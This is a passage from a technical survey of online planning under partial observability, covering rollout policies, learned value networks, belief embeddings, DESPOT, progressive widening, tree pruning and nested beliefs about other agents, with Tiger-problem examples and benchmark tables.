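where $\rho$ is the rollout policy. Inside the tree, the measured policy takes each action as often as the search has tried it, and outside the tree it follows the rollouts. As the search continues, the tree grows and its visits concentrate on good actions, so the rollout policy matters less.

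Letting rollouts use the simulated state, which the simulator has to track anyway, can produce estimates that are far too high. In the Tiger problem, such a rollout opens the prize door at every step and collects 10 points each time, so the estimate is still the same for every belief. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) points out that observations have no value to an agent that knows the true state. A rollout can account for the value of information only if its policy responds to what the agent has observed.

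### Better-informed rollouts

A suitable rule for the Tiger problem is to listen until one side leads by two growls, then open the other door. With three steps left, a rollout under this rule returns +8 with probability 0.72, −3 with probability 0.26 and −102 with probability 0.02. The average of +2.7 is correct, but the standard deviation is about 17, so it takes about 275 rollouts to reduce the standard error to one point. More simulations reduce this noise but would not correct the bias of a random rollout.

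Silver and Veness built such rules into POMCP as "preferred actions". In RockSample, the planner counts the good and bad readings for each rock and prefers to sample rocks with more good readings than bad. If every remaining rock has more bad readings than good, it prefers to drive east and leave. Because the rule depends on the readings, checking a rock can raise the value of a rollout.

The planner chooses at random among the preferred actions during rollouts. It also starts each new node in the tree with ten imaginary visits to every preferred action, all with the highest return seen in trial runs. The first real return then moves an action's average only an eleventh of the way toward that return, so the planner can keep trying a preferred action despite some unlucky returns. In Pac-Man, POMCP's score rose from 260 to over 300 when it preferred to avoid directions with a ghost in view,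 or to head for the ghosts after eating a pill that makes them edible. In Battleship, POMCP did almost as well without preferred actions if it had more simulations.

Other planners depend on hints even more. In *BetaZero*'s experiments, POMCPOW scored 10.22 on RockSample(20, 20) with hand-made estimates and 4.03 without them. However, writing hints requires knowing the problem well, and a bad hint does harm. In Bridge Crossing, the rule of calling for rescue at once misled POMCP.

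Blumenthal and Shani generate the advice automatically from a description of the problem's facts and actions. They simplify the problem by assuming that actions never undo anything, then estimate how many steps each goal would take. Their first version uses only the single simulated state, so it gives information no value. Their second version keeps a set of possible states during the rollout. It allows an action only if the action is possible in all of them, and a sensing action removes the states that disagree with what the agent would observe. Sensing then has value in the rollout because it makes further actions possible.

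They tested both on six problems, with 20 runs each. The largest difference was in Wumpus, where an agent crosses a grid with hidden monsters and pits. To find a safe path, it must sense stenches and breezes from several squares. With 500 simulations per decision, the agent took an average of 56 steps with random rollouts, 34 with the single-state version and 22 with the set of states. The single-state version did slightly better when the agent only had to work out its own position in a grid. Random rollouts were best in a medical problem where the agent tests for one illness after another. The single-state version can also be faster than random rollouts. In a grid with hidden open doors, it took 0.4 seconds per decision, compared with 6.6 seconds for random rollouts, which wandered for a long time.

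For robots, a path planner can guide the rollouts. A vehicle crossing a crowd may receive its main reward only when it reaches its destination, and a shallow tree or a random rollout is unlikely to get that far. Gupta (2024), in *Efficient Continuous Space BeliefMDP Solutions for Navigation and Active Sensing*, describes a planner that computes routes in advance so that it can look up a path to the goal from any point. Each rollout follows that path while reacting to pedestrians. The vehicle's trajectories were faster than those of an earlier method in more than 90% of experiments, without loss of safety. The improvement can't be attributed to the rollouts alone, because the earlier method fixed a path first and searched only over speeds, while Gupta's planner controlled both speed and heading. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon Online POMDP Planning via Rapid State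 Space Sampling*, instead use fast path planning to suggest whole sequences of actions to the search.

Rollouts that head straight for the goal don't capture the value of gathering information. In the LightDark problem, an agent on a line must stop at the origin but sees its position clearly only near a light some distance away, so it should often walk away from the origin, toward the light, first.

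### Learned values and the PUCT rule

A planner can also learn from experience what a situation is worth. It trains a value network to predict the total future reward and uses that prediction at each new node in place of a rollout. It usually trains a policy network as well, which gives each action a probability. AlphaGo Zero used both networks for Go. The search then selects actions by PUCT (UCT with a predictor), which picks the action with the largest value of

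$$Q(b,a) + c\,P(b,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(b)}}{1+N(b,a)}$$

Here $b$ is the belief at the node, $Q(b,a)$ is the average return of action $a$, the $N$ terms are visit counts, and $P(b,a)$ is the probability the policy network assigns to $a$.

In the earlier example of a node with 100 visits, one action averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and another averaged 0.5 over 20, and UCT tried the second action next. If $c$ is 1 and the policy network gives the first action a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the PUCT scores are 0.70 and 0.60, so PUCT selects the first. If the probabilities are swapped, the scores are 0.62 and 0.88, and PUCT selects the second.

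The PUCT bonus for an action shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times it has been tried, rather than to the square root of that number as in UCT. An action that the network gives zero probability gets no bonus, so if the network is wrong, the search may never correct it. Solinas and colleagues therefore mix the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution over legal actions, which still has a weight of one quarter at the end of training. PUCT also needs returns on a known scale, for the same reason that UCT needed a large constant in the Tiger problem. *BetaZero* rescales returns to between 0 and 1 at each node, so that $c$ does not depend on the size of the rewards.

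### How a network takes in a belief

In Go, the network's input is the board, but when the state is hidden, the input also has to describe the agent's uncertainty. A set of particles is an awkward input because the particles have no meaningful order and their number can vary. BetaZero keeps a set of particles at every node but gives the networks only the mean and standard deviation of each state feature. In the Tiger problem, with the tiger's side coded as 0 or 1, the mean alone would fully specify the belief. In LightDark, the mean gives the agent's estimated position and the standard deviation gives the uncertainty in that estimate.

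BetaZero alternates between two steps. It plays many episodes with tree search, recording each belief, the search's score for each action and the total reward that followed. It then trains the value network to predict those rewards and the policy network to match those scores. Updating a belief at every node is slow, which limits the length of the search, and a short search may spend many of its visits on exploration. BetaZero therefore computes the scores from both visit counts and average returns. On RockSample(20, 20), this combination worked better than either measure alone.

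On the LightDark problem with the light at position 10, BetaZero scored 16.77 and POMCPOW scored 0.68. When the experimenters removed the standard deviation from the input, the networks learned poorly. On RockSample(20, 20), BetaZero's policy network alone scored 2.03, while its networks with search scored 13.09. Training took about two hours for that problem and over six hours for a mineral exploration problem, where BetaZero's lead over POMCPOW, 10.67 to 9.43, was smaller than the margin of error.

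Means and standard deviations can also omit information that matters for the decision. Solinas and colleagues give an example with two cells that may each hold an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and either is equally likely. Under the other, both are occupied or both are empty, with equal probability. Each cell is occupied with probability one half under both beliefs, so the means and standard deviations are identical. An action rewarded only when both cells are occupied is never rewarded under the first belief and is rewarded half the time under the second, but a network with these inputs must assign it the same value under both. Gupta similarly objects that when a belief has several separate peaks, its mean may lie where the hidden object almost certainly is not.

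BetaZero also needs a new network for each problem size. *GammaZero* (Mangannavar and Tadepalli, 2026) addresses this by turning the belief into a graph that links objects and actions to facts such as "rock 3 is good", each with its probability. A larger problem only adds nodes, so the same network still works. After training on RockSample problems with at most ten rocks, the network scored 17.8 with 15 rocks, compared with 20.5 for one trained at that size. But the graph stores a separate probability for each fact, so the two beliefs about the cells still look the same.

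### Belief Embedding Tree Search

Belief Embedding Tree Search (BETS), which Solinas and colleagues published in October 2026, gives its networks the compressed belief, called an embedding, that each node stores. When a simulation adds a new node, the planner computes the new embedding from the old one:

1. A generator network turns the old embedding into several hundred guesses at the hidden state.
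2. The simulator applies the action to each guess, and the planner weights each result by how likely it makes the observation.
3. An encoder network turns the weighted set into the new embedding.

The value network then estimates the node's value from the embedding, without a rollout. The encoder averages features of every pair of variables as well as features of single variables. For the two cells, one pair feature could be whether both are occupied. Its average is 0 under the first belief and one half under the second, so the network can distinguish the two beliefs.

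BETS uses PUCT everywhere except at the root, where it draws one state, tries every action from that state with the same random numbers, and repeats this with new states. In a Tiger search, this would prevent one door from looking better merely because the tiger was behind it in fewer of its simulations. After the search, the planner gives each action a weight proportional to $\rho(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where $\rho$ is the mixed policy that also guides PUCT, and takes the action with the largest weight. In RockSample, $\tau$ ends at 0.5, so one extra point of estimated return multiplies an action's weight by about 7.4.

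Solinas and colleagues compared BETS with BetaZero and with three planners that need no training. One of these, AdaOPS, adjusts the number of particles as it searches and keeps upper and lower bounds on each node's value. All the planners had the same number of simulations and particles.

| Problem | BETS with search | BETS policy network alone | BetaZero | Best planner without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
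| RockSample(15, 15) | 20.78 | 20.65 | 19.79 | 21.45 (AdaOPS) |
| RockSample(20, 20) | 14.97 | 13.91 | 11.30 | 10.77 (AdaOPS) |
| LightDark, light at 5 | 3.61 | 3.77 | 3.76 | 3.08 (AdaOPS) |
| LightDark, light at 10 | 13.01 | 13.88 | 14.43 | 3.18 (AdaOPS) |
| Pac-Man, medium maze | 78.08 | 72.42 | 40.87 | 54.20 (DESPOT) |
| Pac-Man, large maze | 78.95 | 77.47 | 69.87 | 60.49 (DESPOT) |

The embedding helped most in Pac-Man, where a ghost might be in any of several corridors and its position is related to its direction of travel. To check that the fault lay in BetaZero's summary rather than a shortage of particles, the researchers trained value networks on the means and variances of 8,192 particles, 16 times as many as BETS used. These networks still predicted returns less accurately than networks trained on embeddings. Removing the pairwise features also hurt, even when the researchers doubled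 the size of the remaining embedding. In LightDark the hidden state is a single number, so a mean and standard deviation describe the belief well, and BetaZero did as well or better.

Search added little to the trained BETS policy. In the large maze, 100 simulations raised the score by about 1.5 points but took 2.3 seconds per decision, compared with 24 milliseconds for the policy network alone. With the light at position 10, search lowered the score. Solinas and colleagues suggest that the tree stays shallow there because every simulated observation is new, so the search mostly compares noisy value estimates at a few nodes.

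### The other agents' actions in a rollout

When several agents share the world, a rollout needs a policy for each of them. In the two-player Tiger problem, the other player greatly affects the reward from a rollout that uses the growls, but not from a random rollout, which earns −30.3 per step whatever happens to the tiger.

Suppose the planning agent has three steps left and, for simplicity, ignores creaks. It plans to listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree and listen again if they don't. A sensible other player also listens for the first two steps, so the plan is worth +2.7. If the rollouts instead choose the other player's actions at random, the other player opens a door during the second step in two thirds of them, which moves the tiger to a random side and makes the first growl useless. The plan is worth −5.75 in those cases and −2.9 overall. Listening at every step is worth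 −3, so the growls now seem to have almost no value.

A larger tree corrects a bad rollout policy for the planning agent, because the search chooses that agent's actions and can find better ones. The other player's actions come from a model, so the search does not correct them in the same way. If the model is inaccurate only in the rollouts, its errors matter less as the tree grows. But if it also supplies the other player's actions inside the tree, values throughout the tree are wrong, and a longer search only finds the best reply to the modeled player instead of the real one.

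An opponent model that plays too well can also mislead the search. *Know your Enemy* (2023) tested tree search in Pommerman, a game in which players try to trap each other with bombs. When a neural network predicted the opponents' moves, the win rate against simple scripted opponents fell sharply. The researchers suggest that the search agents played too defensively because the predicted opponents were too skilled. The agents rarely lost, but many games ended in ties. The network was also slow, which limited the search to 250 simulations per move and may explain part of the fall. The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports that Goodman and Lucas found that an accurate opponent model improved a search agent's play in a simple strategy game.

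The search can also choose the other agents' actions itself. In *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021), every node has a separate bandit problem for each agent, and each agent's choices improve according to its own rewards. The tree therefore needs no fixed model of the other agents, although the rollouts beyond it still need one. The method assumes that the other agents pursue known rewards and choose their actions by a similar search.

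*Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses predictions instead. Before each search, a network predicts several possible paths for every nearby vehicle and gives each a probability. The planner adds up the probabilities of the paths that would collide with its own, ignoring very unlikely ones. This is fast because the planner does not update its beliefs during the search. However, the predicted paths stay fixed while the planner compares manoeuvres, so another driver who would brake to let the car in does not brake in the simulation. The predictions account for the car's last manoeuvre only when the next search begins. POTMMCP, the planner in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023), instead assumes that the other agents follow policies from a known set and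 uses those policies to guide its PUCT search.

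## Pruning and narrowing the tree

Better value estimates let a search stop earlier, but the tree still grows just as fast, by a factor of 18 per step in the two-player Tiger problem. Planners keep the tree manageable by discarding provably inferior actions, sampling so that most branches never enter the tree, and, after each real step, dropping the branches that the actual observation rules out.

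An agent loses nothing by dropping branches that its actions and observations have ruled out. If an agent with a complete five-step tree listens and hears a growl from the left and nothing else, it keeps 104,976 of the tree's 1.9 million leaves. Reusing the remaining subtree causes errors only if it no longer fits the problem. *POMDP-based Object Search with Growing State Space and Hybrid Action Domain* (2026) covers tasks where new possible states appear along the way, so the values in an old tree may be wrong for the new belief. It treats inaccuracies in the reused values as estimation errors and bounds the resulting loss.

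### Proving that an action is inferior

To discard an action safely, a planner needs an upper bound on its value and a lower bound on the value of an alternative. In the one-player Tiger problem with three steps left and a belief of 0.5, opening a door has an expected immediate reward of −45. Each of the two later steps can add at most 10, so opening is worth at most −25. Listening three times is worth −3, so listening first is worth at least that much. The planner can therefore delete both door-opening actions and their subtrees, which make up two thirds of the tree, without running a simulation.

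After a growl from the left, with two steps remaining, these simple bounds no longer rule out opening the right door. Opening it is worth at most −6.5 + 10 = 3.5, and listening twice is worth −2. But if the planner looks one step further, it finds that listening, then opening the door if the growls agree, is worth about 3.7, so it can rule out opening the door immediately here too. *StochSIPP* (2026), which presents a path planner for uncertain moving obstacles, proves that pruning of this kind never removes an optimal action. This requires that the bounds are valid and that the value credited to the best known plan comes from a policy the agent could carry out.

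POMCP cannot prune this way because its averages are not bounds. An action's average may be low by chance, so the search keeps returning to bad actions. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, add true bounds to POMCP by recording the exact probability of each simulated trajectory. They compute the upper bound by assuming that everything not yet simulated turns out as well as possible, and the lower bound by assuming that it turns out as badly as possible. Suppose the simulated trajectories cover 90% of the probability for one three-step Tiger plan. Total rewards lie between −300 and +30, a range of 330 points, so the missing 10% leaves the bounds 33 points apart.

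The intervals shrink as the search covers more trajectories, and the planner can stop as soon as only one action is left at the root. However, this method needs the transition and observation probabilities, so a simulator alone is not enough. In a long problem with many observations, even many simulations cover little of the total probability, and the intervals may stay too wide for the planner to prune any actions.

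### DESPOT: planning on a fixed set of scenarios

DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) combines bounds with sampling. It starts by drawing $K$ scenarios, each consisting of a start state sampled from the current belief and a random number between 0 and 1 for every future step. Within a scenario, the same sequence of actions always produces the same states and observations. In the Tiger problem, a scenario might start with the tiger on the left and have 0.30 as its first number. If the simulator produces a growl from the correct side whenever the number is below 0.85, listening first in this scenario always produces a growl from the left.

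Within a scenario, each sequence of actions therefore leads to exactly one sequence of observations. The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and depth $D$, a full tree has $|A|^D|Z|^D$ leaves. A DESPOT tree has at most $K|A|^D$, because each of the $|A|^D$ action sequences leads to at most $K$ leaves, one per scenario. The table gives both numbers for 3 actions, 6 observations and 100 scenarios.

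| Depth | Leaves in the full tree | Most leaves in the DESPOT tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 | 24,300 |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | 5.9 million |

The DESPOT tree still triples with every step because sampling reduces only the observations. The planner therefore uses bounds to avoid building most of it. The lower bound at a node is the average return of a simple default policy over the scenarios that reach the node. The upper bound can be as crude as the largest possible reward at every step. A tighter one is the value for an agent that can see the state. The search then repeats four steps:

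1. From the root, follow the action with the highest upper bound.
2. Among the observations that can come next, follow the one whose node adds most to the remaining uncertainty at the root. This is the node with the largest gap between its bounds, after subtracting its share of the gap that the search is aiming for at the root.
3. At the edge of the tree, add a node for every action and every observation that occurs in the scenarios there, and compute its bounds.
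4. Update the bounds along the path back to the root.

When time runs out or the bounds at the root are close enough, the agent takes the action with the best lower bound. After $N$ rounds the tree has at most $N(D+K)$ nodes. The search is a form of branch and bound. Once an action's upper bound falls below another's, step 1 stops choosing it and returns to it only if the other action's upper bound falls below its own. Choosing actions by their upper bounds also explains why DESPOT succeeded in Bridge Crossing, where POMCP turned back and called for rescue. The upper bound for walking on stays high until the search has examined the far end of the bridge, even if the returns along the way are poor.

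### The penalty on large plans

The best plan for $K$ sampled scenarios may be bad in reality. *DESPOT* demonstrates this with a problem called Adventurer. A treasure worth between 101 and 150 points lies four moves away, and a noisy sensor reports its value at every step. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the adventurer's vehicle, which loses 10 points and ends the game, so the best plan is to stay put.

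With two possible treasure values, 500 scenarios were enough for the planner to stay put every time. With 50 possible values, it chose to drive in about half of 1,000 trials. The 50 sensor readings split the scenarios into small groups. In a group of five, there is a 19% chance that at most one vehicle breaks down on the next move. Several groups will therefore make the journey look safe by luck, and the planner drives on only in those groups.

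DESPOT counters this by maximizing

$$\hat{V}_\pi - \lambda|\pi|$$

where $\hat{V}_\pi$ is the plan's average return over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in the plan, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. A plan with a separate response to every sensor reading must now earn enough to justify its size. At nodes with too few scenarios to do so, the planner stops searching and uses the default policy. In Adventurer, the penalty raised the average score from −6.06 to 0, the score for staying put. In Pac-Man, with 1,024 possible observations, it raised the score from 270 to 318. RockSample has only three observations, and the best penalty there was zero.

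The penalty comes from a theorem about how many scenarios planning needs. If some near-optimal plan has $|\pi|$ decision points, a number of scenarios proportional to $|\pi|\ln(|\pi||A||Z|)$ is enough to find a near-optimal plan with high probability. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of observations $|Z|$, so even millions of observations are manageable if a small plan works well.

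Laser Tag tests this prediction. A robot chases a target around a small grid using laser readings in eight directions, which makes about 1.5 million possible observations. DESPOT scored −8.45 and POMCP −19.58, a gap of 11 points, compared with 4 to 6 on the RockSample problems. But POMCP used a weak rollout policy. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) gave POMCP a better policy, and POMCP scored −14.1 to DESPOT's −8.9. The weak policy therefore seems to account for about half of the original gap.

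DESPOT's performance depends on its default policy and bounds. In Pac-Man, it scored below zero with a default policy of always moving north, and about 317 with a default that reacted to ghosts and either of two upper bounds. Solinas and colleagues could not feasibly compute good upper bounds for RockSample(20, 20) and had to use a fixed one. DESPOT scored 0.28 there, compared with 19.45 on RockSample(15, 15). The larger problem is harder for every planner, but the score fell far less for BETS, which uses a trained value network instead of bounds.

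### When every observation is new

The readings in Laser Tag are whole numbers. If a sensor instead returns precise real numbers, no two simulations produce the same observation. In POMCP, every simulation then adds a new branch just below the first action, and the tree never grows deeper than one step.

Progressive widening limits the number of branches to $kN^\alpha$, where $N$ is the number of visits and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, an action tried 100 times can have at most 10 observation branches, and one tried 10,000 times can have at most 100. When an action is at its limit, simulations follow existing branches, so the tree can deepen.

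But each branch still has only the particle that created it, and every simulation that enters the branch continues from that state. Below the first step, the planner is therefore solving a problem in which the state is visible. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of this planner converges to the QMDP values, which assume that the agent will see the true state after one step. Those values are wrong for a problem in which the state stays hidden, and running more simulations does not correct them.

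Suppose the agent's microphone in the Tiger problem returns a real number, and the agent can also wait, which has a reward of 0 and records only noise. Each branch below waiting contains a single particle, which fixes the tiger's position, so the planner calculates that the agent will open the correct door next and earn +10. It calculates the same result after listening, but listening has a reward of −1, so the agent waits. At the next step, it waits again for the same reason.

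Sunberg and Kochenderfer's POMCPOW repairs this with weighted particles. When a simulation goes down an existing branch, the planner adds the simulated state to that branch, weighted by the likelihood of the branch's observation in that state. It then draws a particle from the branch according to the weights and continues the simulation from there. A branch for a loud growl on the left collects particles with the tiger on either side, but the ones on the left have more weight. Listening now has value because the weight in a branch below it is mostly on one side, while the weight below waiting remains evenly split. Unlike POMCP, POMCPOW needs a formula for the likelihoods.

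The researchers also tested PFT-DPW, which combines progressive widening with a fixed number of weighted particles at every node. In their version of LightDark, stopping at the origin earns 100 points and stopping anywhere else loses 100. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target at any range with active sonar, but this alerts the target and lowers the chance of a hit to 60%. In Multilane, a car changes lanes among drivers whose habits it cannot observe directly.

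| Planner | LightDark | Sub Hunt | Multilane |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
| POMCP with progressive widening only | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | not tested |

In LightDark and Sub Hunt, the agent has to give something up to gain information, and the planners without weighted particles did about as badly as QMDP. DESPOT has the same weakness because its scenarios also separate after one precise observation. In Multilane, the car learns about the other drivers by watching them, so ignoring the value of information did little harm and DESPOT did best. Grouping the readings into coarse intervals gave POMCP the top score in LightDark, 61.1, but did not help in Sub Hunt, where each observation consists of eight sonar readings.

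Progressive widening can also limit the number of actions when they are continuous, such as steering angles. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2020) balances trying actions close to the best one so far against trying actions elsewhere. It proves convergence for VOWSS, an algorithm intended mainly for theory, and introduces VOMCPOW, a practical planner based on the same idea.

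### Merging beliefs and skipping observations

Progressive widening limits the number of branches without checking whether they differ meaningfully. *Adaptive Online Packing-guided Search for POMDPs* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdaOPS, a planner that compares branches. It gives all the branches below an action the same particles with different weights. If the weights in two branches differ by a total of at most $\delta$, it merges the branches and searches only one.

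If the other player in the two-player Tiger problem is certain to listen for now, any creak is a false alarm, and the six observations lead to only two different beliefs about the tiger. If the planner merges observations that lead to the same belief, a five-step tree has 7,776 leaves instead of 1.9 million.

Wu and colleagues show that the values of two beliefs at distance $\delta$ differ by at most $R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$, plus an allowance for sampling error, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. This limit can be very loose. In the Tiger problem with $\gamma = 0.95$, beliefs of 0.95 and 0.97 are 0.04 apart, so the limit allows their values to differ by 80 points. In practice, Wu and colleagues chose settings by trial runs.

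AdaOPS, which otherwise searches much like DESPOT, beat DESPOT and POMCPOW on all five test problems. In Laser Tag it scored −8.31, compared with −10.71 for DESPOT and −10.15 for POMCPOW. Without merging observations, its score fell to −9.84 in Laser Tag and from 3.79 to 1.50 in LightDark. Merging made almost no difference in RockSample, where there are few observations.

*Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) removes all the observation branches at some nodes. The planner computes a lower bound on each action's value from an agent that ignores the observations there, and an upper bound from one that sees the true state. If one action's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, that action is the best in the original problem. Otherwise, the planner restores the observations at some nodes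 and compares the bounds again. In the three-step Tiger problem, an agent that ignores every growl can still get −3 by listening, while one that opens a door first can get at most −25, even if it sees the tiger afterward. The planner can therefore choose to listen first without building any observation branches.

In a task where a robot navigates by noisy beacons, this method cut one planner's running time over ten steps from 346 seconds to 21, with almost the same reward. A version based on POMCP scored 7.53 with 0.05 seconds of planning, while POMCP needed 2.5 seconds to score 7.46. Kong and Indelman describe this as a 50-fold speedup, but POMCP's score rises slowly with planning time, from 6.99 at 0.05 seconds to 7.35 at one second, so even a small lead in reward looks like a large saving in time. With equal planning time, the new version's rewards were 7–10% higher than POMCP's.

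### What a smaller tree can miss

The methods differ in what they guarantee about the chosen action.

| Method | How it shrinks the tree | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Barenboim and Indelman | Deletes actions with bounds that cover all unseen futures | Never deletes the best action, if the model's probabilities are correct |
| Kong and Indelman | Removes observations at some nodes | Same first action as the full problem once the bounds separate; with sampled bounds, only with high probability |
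| DESPOT | Keeps only the observations in $K$ scenarios and penalizes large plans | Near-optimal with high probability, if a small good plan exists |
| AdaOPS | Merges similar beliefs | Near-optimal with high probability, proved for a version without resampling |
| POMCPOW | Limits branches by visit count | None when introduced |

A method with a guarantee can still discard an information-gathering plan if its settings are wrong. Suppose DESPOT's default policy in the Tiger problem is always to listen, which is worth −3 over three steps. Listening twice and then opening a door if the growls agree is worth +2.7, or 5.7 more. In the one-player game, this plan needs five decision points: the start, one after each possible first growl, and one after each matching pair. With $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 5, less than the gain of 5.7, so DESPOT keeps the plan.

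In the two-player game, false creaks split the same plan into 25 decision points. The planner could cover only the histories without creaks, which again takes five decision points, but those histories make up 81% of the cases, so the gain falls to 4.6. That is less than the penalty, so the planner keeps listening and never opens a door. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it keeps the plan. *DESPOT* tested both values and three others in trial runs for each problem.

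Rare replies by another agent are easy to miss for a different reason, which is that the planner's sampled scenarios may include too few of them. Suppose a car at a junction gains 5 points by crossing now instead of waiting, but there is a 1% chance that the other driver fails to yield, which would lose 1,000 points. The expected loss from a crash is 10 points, so the car should wait. With 100 scenarios, there is a 37% chance that none includes the crash, in which case the planner chooses to cross. With 500 scenarios, the planner still chooses to cross about 12% of the time because too few of them include the crash.

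Searching the same scenarios for longer does not help. Drawing new ones at each step can make things worse, because one misleading sample is enough to make the car drive off. If it replans three times while waiting, with 100 new scenarios each time and nothing else changed, it has about a 75% chance of crossing. *DESPOT* mentions importance sampling as a possible remedy for overfitting. Here, this would mean drawing crashes more often than they really occur and giving each one less weight to compensate.

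Pruning with valid bounds would avoid this mistake. Until the search has simulated the other driver failing to yield, the lower bound for crossing has to allow for the worst outcome in the missing 1% of cases, so the planner cannot prune waiting. The exact method for teams in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) likewise discards one agent's policy only if some alternative is better under every possible belief about the state and the other agents' policies. It therefore keeps a policy that is best against just one unusual reply. Both safeguards cover only replies that are possible under the model.

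## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

A planner prepares only for the replies that its model of the other agent allows, so its choices depend on that model. In most of the calculations so far, the other Tiger player opened doors at a fixed rate. The I-POMDP of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi replaces the fixed rate with a second planner, which has its own belief about the tiger and opens a door when that belief makes opening worthwhile. The planning agent cannot see the other player's belief, so it keeps a belief about what the other player believes.

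### The other agent as part of the hidden state

Call the planning agent $i$ and the other agent $j$. An I-POMDP has six components, like a POMDP: $\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i\rangle$. The actions $A$ are now joint actions, as in a POSG, but the larger change is to the states. An interactive state combines a physical state with a model of the other agent:

$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

With more agents, an interactive state includes one model for each of them.

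A model contains whatever the planning agent needs to predict the other agent's next action. The simplest models, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call subintentional, are mechanical rules, such as choosing each action with equal probability. An intentional model treats the other agent as a rational planner. It consists of that agent's current belief and its frame, which is the rest of its planning problem: its actions and observations, the probabilities that govern them, its rewards and its horizon. In the Tiger problem, the frame includes how accurately the other player hears and how many points it loses for opening the tiger's door. If the planning agent knows the frame, it only has to estimate the other agent's belief.

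Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change or observe another's model. The planning agent can therefore influence the other agent's beliefs only by doing something the other agent may notice, such as opening a door that creaks. It learns about those beliefs only through the effects of the other agent's actions.

If the other player also models the planning agent, its belief covers the planning agent's belief, which covers the other player's belief, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid this regress by building beliefs from the bottom up:

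- A level-0 belief is a probability distribution over physical states alone. A level-0 agent treats the other agent's actions as noise, so its planning problem is an ordinary POMDP.
- A level-1 belief covers the physical states and the level-0 models of the other agent.
- A level-2 belief covers the physical states and the other agent's models up to level 1, and higher levels continue in the same way.

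To plan at level 2, an agent first solves the level-0 models to get probabilities for a level-0 agent's actions. With those probabilities, it can solve the level-1 models as POMDPs too, and then its own problem. The recursion stops at level 0, so the planner can compute a finitely nested belief, but it can only approximate an infinitely nested one.

### The belief update, term by term

After the planning agent takes action $a_i$ and observes $o_i$, its new belief is

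$$b_i'(s',m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j)\sum_{a_j}\Pr(a_j\mid m_j)\,T(s,a,s')\,O_i(s',a,o_i)\sum_{o_j}O_j(s',a,o_j)\,\mathbf{1}[m_j \to m_j']$$

where $a$ is the joint action. The last factor is 1 if an agent with model $m_j$ that takes $a_j$ and observes $o_j$ ends up with model $m_j'$, and 0 otherwise. The formula combines five operations:

1. Predict the other agent's action by solving its model, which gives $\Pr(a_j \mid m_j)$. If several actions are equally good, each gets the same probability.
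2. Use $T$ to find where the joint action may lead.
3. Use $O_j$ to work out what the other agent may have observed there.
4. Update the other agent's belief for each of those observations. For a level-0 agent this is the ordinary POMDP update. For a higher level it is this same formula, one level down.
5. Use $O_i$ to weigh each result by how well it explains the planning agent's own observation.

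Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through a case where the planning agent knows that the other player starts with a belief of 0.5. The agent listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The model predicts that a player at 0.5 will listen, so the tiger stays where it is. The other player hears a growl from one side or the other, and its belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15. Creaks don't affect its belief yet, because moving the tiger to a random side leaves a belief of 0.5 unchanged.

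| Tiger | Other player hears | Its new belief in "left" | Probability before own observation | Probability after own observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | growl left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | growl right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | growl left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | growl right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows add up to 0.85, the same belief about the tiger as in the one-player game. The planning agent also believes, with probability 0.745, that the other player has heard a growl from the left. If both keep listening, the agent can work out when the other player is likely to open a door, and which one.

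### One creak at three levels

Suppose the planning agent has a belief $b$ that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a creak. If it concludes that the other player opened a door with probability $q$, its belief before it counts the new growl becomes

$$(1-q)\,b + q \times 0.5$$

because an opened door sends the tiger to a random side. The creak is the same for every agent, but $q$ depends on what the agent thinks the other player believed.

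A level-0 agent needs a noise rate, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive from a player with one step left. Such a player opens a door only when its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If every belief is equally likely, it opens each door with probability 0.1. For simplicity, suppose that both players use these thresholds at every step and start with a belief of 0.5. The planning agent has listened at every step and heard only growls from the left. It now hears its first creak, from the right. The table gives $q$ and the change in the agent's belief before it accounts for the latest growl.

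| First creak at | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | $q$ = 0.70; 0.85 → 0.60 | $q$ = 0; stays at 0.85 | $q$ = 0; stays at 0.85 |
| Step 3 | $q$ = 0.70; 0.97 → 0.64 | $q$ = 0.97; 0.97 → 0.51 | $q$ = 0.98; 0.97 → 0.51 |
| Step 4 | $q$ = 0.70; 0.99 → 0.65 | $q$ = 0.82; 0.99 → 0.59 | $q$ = 0; stays at 0.98 |

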